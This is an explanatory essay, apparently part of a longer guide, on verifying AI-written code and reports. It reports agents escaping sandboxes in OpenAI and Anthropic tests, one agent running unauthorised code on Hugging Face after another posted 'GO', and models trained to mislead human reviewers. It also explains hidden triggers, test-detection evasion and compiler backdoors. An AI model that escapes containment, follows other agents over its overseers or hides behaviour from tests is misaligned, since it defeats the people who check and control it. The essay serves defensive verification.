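1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

If an attempt has a 0.01% chance (*P*) of getting through two independent layers, 10,000 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. According to METR, OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and the message board let one agent's discovery help all the others. The risk from repeated attempts gives the firm another reason to limit how many patches an agent may submit, besides the information each verdict can leak.

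### Is a better sandbox enough?

Some security specialists think the 2026 escape shows only that OpenAI built a poor sandbox. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, by solomonh, quotes a commentator who argues that an "escape" is just another name for a badly built sandbox. Another critic, Keirstead, told The Stack that agents should have requested packages from people or programs outside the sandbox and received them in a read-only folder. Keirstead added that high-security tests often use a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped from most networks with the right tools. On this view, the models' abilities explain little of what happened. Coder's chief executive, in TechRadar, also calls the escape a "red herring", though Coder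 is a software vendor with an interest in the market it is writing about.

OpenAI let agents under test write to a shared service that had its own internet connection. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One reason is that it's easier to judge afterwards whether isolation was built correctly. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents used flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic's connection was open in January, and nobody noticed until July.

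Stronger sandboxes don't address a problem that Green, a cryptographer, describes in a passage quoted by Willison. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet they altered one another's behaviour through notes they left in Artifactory. Green suggests that if people's personal assistants influenced one another in the same way through email, shared documents or Slack, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next. In an example from OpenAI's summary, one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

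An assistant has to read messages from other people to be useful, so its developers can't isolate it completely. They also need to monitor what it does and train it to refuse bad instructions. But training can't dependably replace isolation. In Anthropic's simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were still willing to about 30% of the time.

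The case for relying on isolation is much stronger when the task is to check a finished artefact. The invoicing patch needs no colleagues, messages or internet connection, and only has to return a number. The firm can therefore remove the services that failed at OpenAI instead of trying to perfect them. The main remaining risk is a flaw in the virtual machine or the processor. If the patch came from a model that can find such flaws, the firm should test it on a separate computer that holds nothing else of value, then wipe or replace the computer.

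## What can a bad artefact still hide when isolation holds?

The invoicing patch can still be bad even if it never escapes from its virtual machine, nobody tampers with the verdict, and it passes. The sandbox limits what the patch can reach, and the harness bases the verdict on real outputs, but neither shows what the patch does with inputs that nobody tried. People reading the results can also miss things.

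### Rare triggers

Imagine that the patch calculates tax correctly unless the customer's 64-bit order reference has one particular value, in which case it charges no tax. There are 2⁶⁴ possible references. If the firm runs *n* tests with different random references, the chance that one of them is the bad value is

n / 2⁶⁴

For a million tests, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 18 trillion. Testing every reference at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

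A million passes are still useful evidence. If the patch miscalculated more than about three invoices in a million, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all million tests. So the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is lower than that, as long as real invoices resemble the test ones. This is reassuring about random faults but much less so about a planted one, because anyone who knows the bad reference can put it on every order.

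Accidental mistakes can be just as hard to find by testing. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a one-line function, which adds one to a whole number, from C into Python. All three wrote the obvious line. Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, but C's usually have 32 bits, and adding one to the largest has no defined result. The two versions therefore differ on one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and none of the models flagged the difference. Even testing that input wouldn't show which version was right, because that depends on what the original programmer intended.

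*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) studies code that stays dormant until an event triggers it, such as a certain date or the arrival of a particular text message on the phone. Some testing tools force programs down branches they would not normally take. But the paper points out that one such tool forces only the branches that guard malicious code, so it has to recognise that code first.

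Code review works better for this kind of fault. A line that compares an order reference with one long number looks odd however rarely it runs. The firm can help the reviewer by recording which lines ran during the tests, since a line that never ran needs an explanation. The record doesn't help with the C function, whose only line runs in every test.

A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can find faults like that one. The firm would ask it whether any invoice makes the patch's total differ from the correct one. If the solver finishes, it returns such an invoice or proves that none exists, without trying the references one at a time. As with the Riemann proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement of "correct" is the intended one.

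*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) compared a solver with ordinary static analysis, which examines code without running it and often looks for known dangerous patterns. The comparison used 250 programs written by models that are now old. The solver proved a flaw in 90 programs, and six static-analysis tools together missed 88 of them. The comparison favours the solver because it covers only flaws the solver had already found. The authors' company also makes the solver-based analyser.

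One of their examples shows how much a proof depends on its assumptions. A program multiplies the number of items in a list by four to decide how many bytes of memory to reserve. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product for a list of 2³⁰ + 1 items wraps round to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion items. But most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64-bit arithmetic, where the product fits.

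Blain and Noiseux also asked the models to review their own flawed programs, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 as flawed. A second review by a model takes little effort and is therefore probably worthwhile. However, the trial included no sound programs, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

### Why no checker can decide every case

A solver may run out of time on a complicated program, and no improvement can make a checker succeed on all of them. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this for any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. "Calculates tax correctly" is such a property, and the argument goes like this:

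1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program calculates tax correctly.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that runs P, throws away its result and then calculates the tax correctly.
3. If P eventually stops, Q calculates tax correctly. If P runs for ever, Q never gives a total.
4. The checker's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P stops.
5. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can reveal this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

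Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but particular programs may still be easy to check. The firm can restrict what it accepts, for example to tax calculations that use fixed-size numbers and loops with a fixed limit, which a solver can often check. The firm could also require the agent to supply a proof with the patch. Either rule would reject some sound patches.

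### Programs that behave differently under test

A program can also look for signs that it is being tested and hide its harmful behaviour when it finds them. The best measurements of this come from malware. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 183,340 Windows programs, most of them malicious, with a tool that recognises 53 techniques for detecting or frustrating analysis. More than 40% of the malicious samples from 2020 used at least one of these techniques, compared with about 30% in 2016. The tool covered only publicly documented techniques, so the true figures may be higher.

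Some malware looks for side effects of analysis, such as traces of a virtual machine, unusually little memory or operations that take longer than normal. Other malware waits until the analysis is likely to have ended. Maffia and colleagues found that harmless software commonly uses four of the same techniques for ordinary reasons, so this behaviour doesn't prove bad intent. We also can't infer from their figures how often an AI's patch would behave this way, because criminals designed the malware to avoid detection.

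Malware analysts respond by running a program in several environments and comparing its behaviour, or by using a physical computer instead of a virtual machine. Using a physical computer is slower and harder to automate. The firm could run the same invoices in two different environments and investigate any difference in the totals. Matching totals are weaker evidence than differing ones, because both environments may lack whatever would trigger any bad behaviour in the patch.

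More realistic tests remove the easiest clues that an artefact is being tested. The firm can replace customers called "Test" with plausible names, vary the amounts and set the clock past the next year-end. But a fully realistic test would need the live exchange-rate service, real customer data and the firm's own network, which would bring back the risks the sandbox removed.

The firm may find it easier to make real use resemble the test. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines had become less common, probably because so many companies now run servers in virtual machines. If the firm runs the released program in the same kind of virtual machine as the tests, with nearly the same permissions, the patch has fewer differences to detect. For a simple calculation, the firm could use a WebAssembly module that receives one invoice and has no clock, network or files. If the firm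 used a fresh copy of the module for each invoice, the module could respond only to that invoice.

Monitoring after release can catch faults whose triggers were missing from the tests, because real use may eventually supply those triggers. The firm's comparison of old and new totals would show if tax suddenly disappeared. An accountant who checks the comparison before the bills go out can prevent the first wrong bill, but a check at the end of the month can only find wrong bills that customers already have. The comparison also needs a reliable second total, and it will miss any error smaller than the differences the firm investigates.

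### Repeated submission

The formula for repeated escape attempts also applies to verdicts. If *p* is now the probability that a bad patch passes, at least one of *n* independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Bad patches submitted | If 1% of them pass | If 0.1% of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

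An agent that learns from each failure may do better than this, while one that keeps submitting nearly the same patch may do worse.

Some attempts will also be sound. Let *s* be the probability that an attempt is sound, and suppose that sound patches always pass. The first patch to pass is then sound with probability

s / (s + (1 − s)p)

The chance that a passing artefact is sound doesn't depend on the number of attempts, *n*, so more attempts make a pass more likely without making it more trustworthy. If a bad artefact has a 1% chance of passing (*p*), a passing artefact is about 99% likely to be sound when half the attempts are sound, but only about 50% likely when one in a hundred is. The firm doesn't know the share of attempts that are sound, *s*, but a long run of failures suggests that it is low. A pass on the 150th attempt therefore deserves less trust than a pass on the first.

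Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on small programming tasks. On one benchmark, they generated at least 200 solutions per task, used the original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with a much larger set of tests. Solutions that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. When accepting a wrong solution counted as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The models are now old, but the formula applies to any model and any imperfect test. Stroebl and colleagues contrast unit tests with proof checkers, which accept no invalid proofs. An agent can safely submit as many proofs as it likes to a proof checker, unless the checker's kernel has a bug or the statement to be proved is badly written.

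For the patch, the firm can limit the number of attempts. With *p* at 1%, a limit of five keeps the chance of a false acceptance just under 5%. The limit has to cover every submission for the task, including those from new sessions and other agents. Otherwise, the agent's operator could start again whenever the attempts ran out.

The firm can also keep a second set of tests for patches that pass the first. If each set wrongly passes 1% of bad patches and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 bad patches gets through falls from 87% with one set to about 2% with both. As with layers of isolation, a weakness common to both sets would undo much of that gain. Each verdict from the second set also reveals a little about its tests, so the firm should replace them from time to time.

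Training a model against the verifier causes a more lasting problem. Training reinforces whatever passes, so *p* depends on the producer as well as the tests, and a rate measured before training may be far too low afterwards. The firm should base release decisions on tests that were not used in training.

Human verifiers have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by rewarding answers that people were predicted to prefer, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people's false-positive rate (how often they judged a wrong answer correct) rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. The researchers had not tried to make the models deceptive.

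### Compromised tools

A reviewer who reads the patch's source code also relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a compiler could insert malicious code without leaving any trace in its own source. When the altered compiler compiles the login program, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source, it adds the code that performs both insertions to the new compiler. Its author can then restore the original source, and every later version built with it will still be compromised.

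Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. Thompson adds that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could alter a program just as a compiler can, and that such alterations are harder to detect at lower levels. Rebuilding the invoicing program on a clean machine wouldn't reveal an alteration made by the compiler if that machine used the same compiler, because both builds would contain it.

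Comparing the output of two different compilers doesn't work directly, because honest compilers also produce different machine code from the same source. David A. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he presents in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) and in a dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A was built by compiling its own source with itself. The check then has three steps:

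1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, A₁, has different machine code from A but should behave as A's source prescribes.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A₁, to produce A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, byte for byte.

If A contains no hidden alteration, A and A₂ should be identical, because two compilers with the same behaviour produced them from the same source. If A does contain one, A₂ should lack it, and the comparison will show a difference.

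The method assumes that T doesn't contain the same alteration, though T may have other faults. It also requires the exact source and settings used to build A, compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and trustworthy equipment for the comparison. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check that source for faults and backdoors. The firm would need this method mainly if it let an AI build or maintain its compiler. For an ordinary patch, it can use an established compiler that the agent has never been able to change.

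### Misleading reports and tired reviewers

The agent's PDF report can mislead the accountant even if it contains no code and every sentence is true. For example, it might quote the reduced tax rate for books and leave out an exception for audiobooks.

Language-model reviewers are particularly poor at noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

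*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical notes. Eight simple judges compared a faulty note with a correct one. Counting ties as half, they ranked the correct note higher 79–94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when something had been left out. Guessing would give 50%. Judges improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most omissions. The firm can similarly list what the report must cover before anyone reads it.

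People miss many errors of both kinds. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that Biro and colleagues gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it adequately, and Epocrates reports that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The simulation was small, but the participants were experts working in their own field.

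Reviewers may also skip a check that software could do easily. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference on AI. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences. The firm's procedure for links would catch these citations before the accountant reads the report.

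The amount of AI-written work makes careful reading harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss a fault nobody had triggered yet.

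Labelling work as AI-written may have a limited effect on how people review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they read human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label made them look at the code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but they didn't scan it more thoroughly. The study didn't measure whether they found more faults.

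An agent's actions seem even harder to review carefully than its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger isn't enough to make developers check actions carefully.

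Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to promote the classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

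The testers in that experiment refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

People may review an agent's actions better when they get fewer and clearer requests. Anthropic says its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. The two kinds of request differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. But in a simulation with assumed rates of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer requests helped only if the remaining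 ones covered the actions that mattered.

The accountant should therefore get one question about what the patch does, such as whether to release a version that changes the totals on 212 invoices, 209 of which include books. The three invoices without books then stand out, as they might not in a long list of code changes. The firm can also measure how many faults its reviewers catch by occasionally including a patch with a known fault. If a reviewer finds only two of ten such faults, the firm should give that reviewer less to check or present the changes differently.
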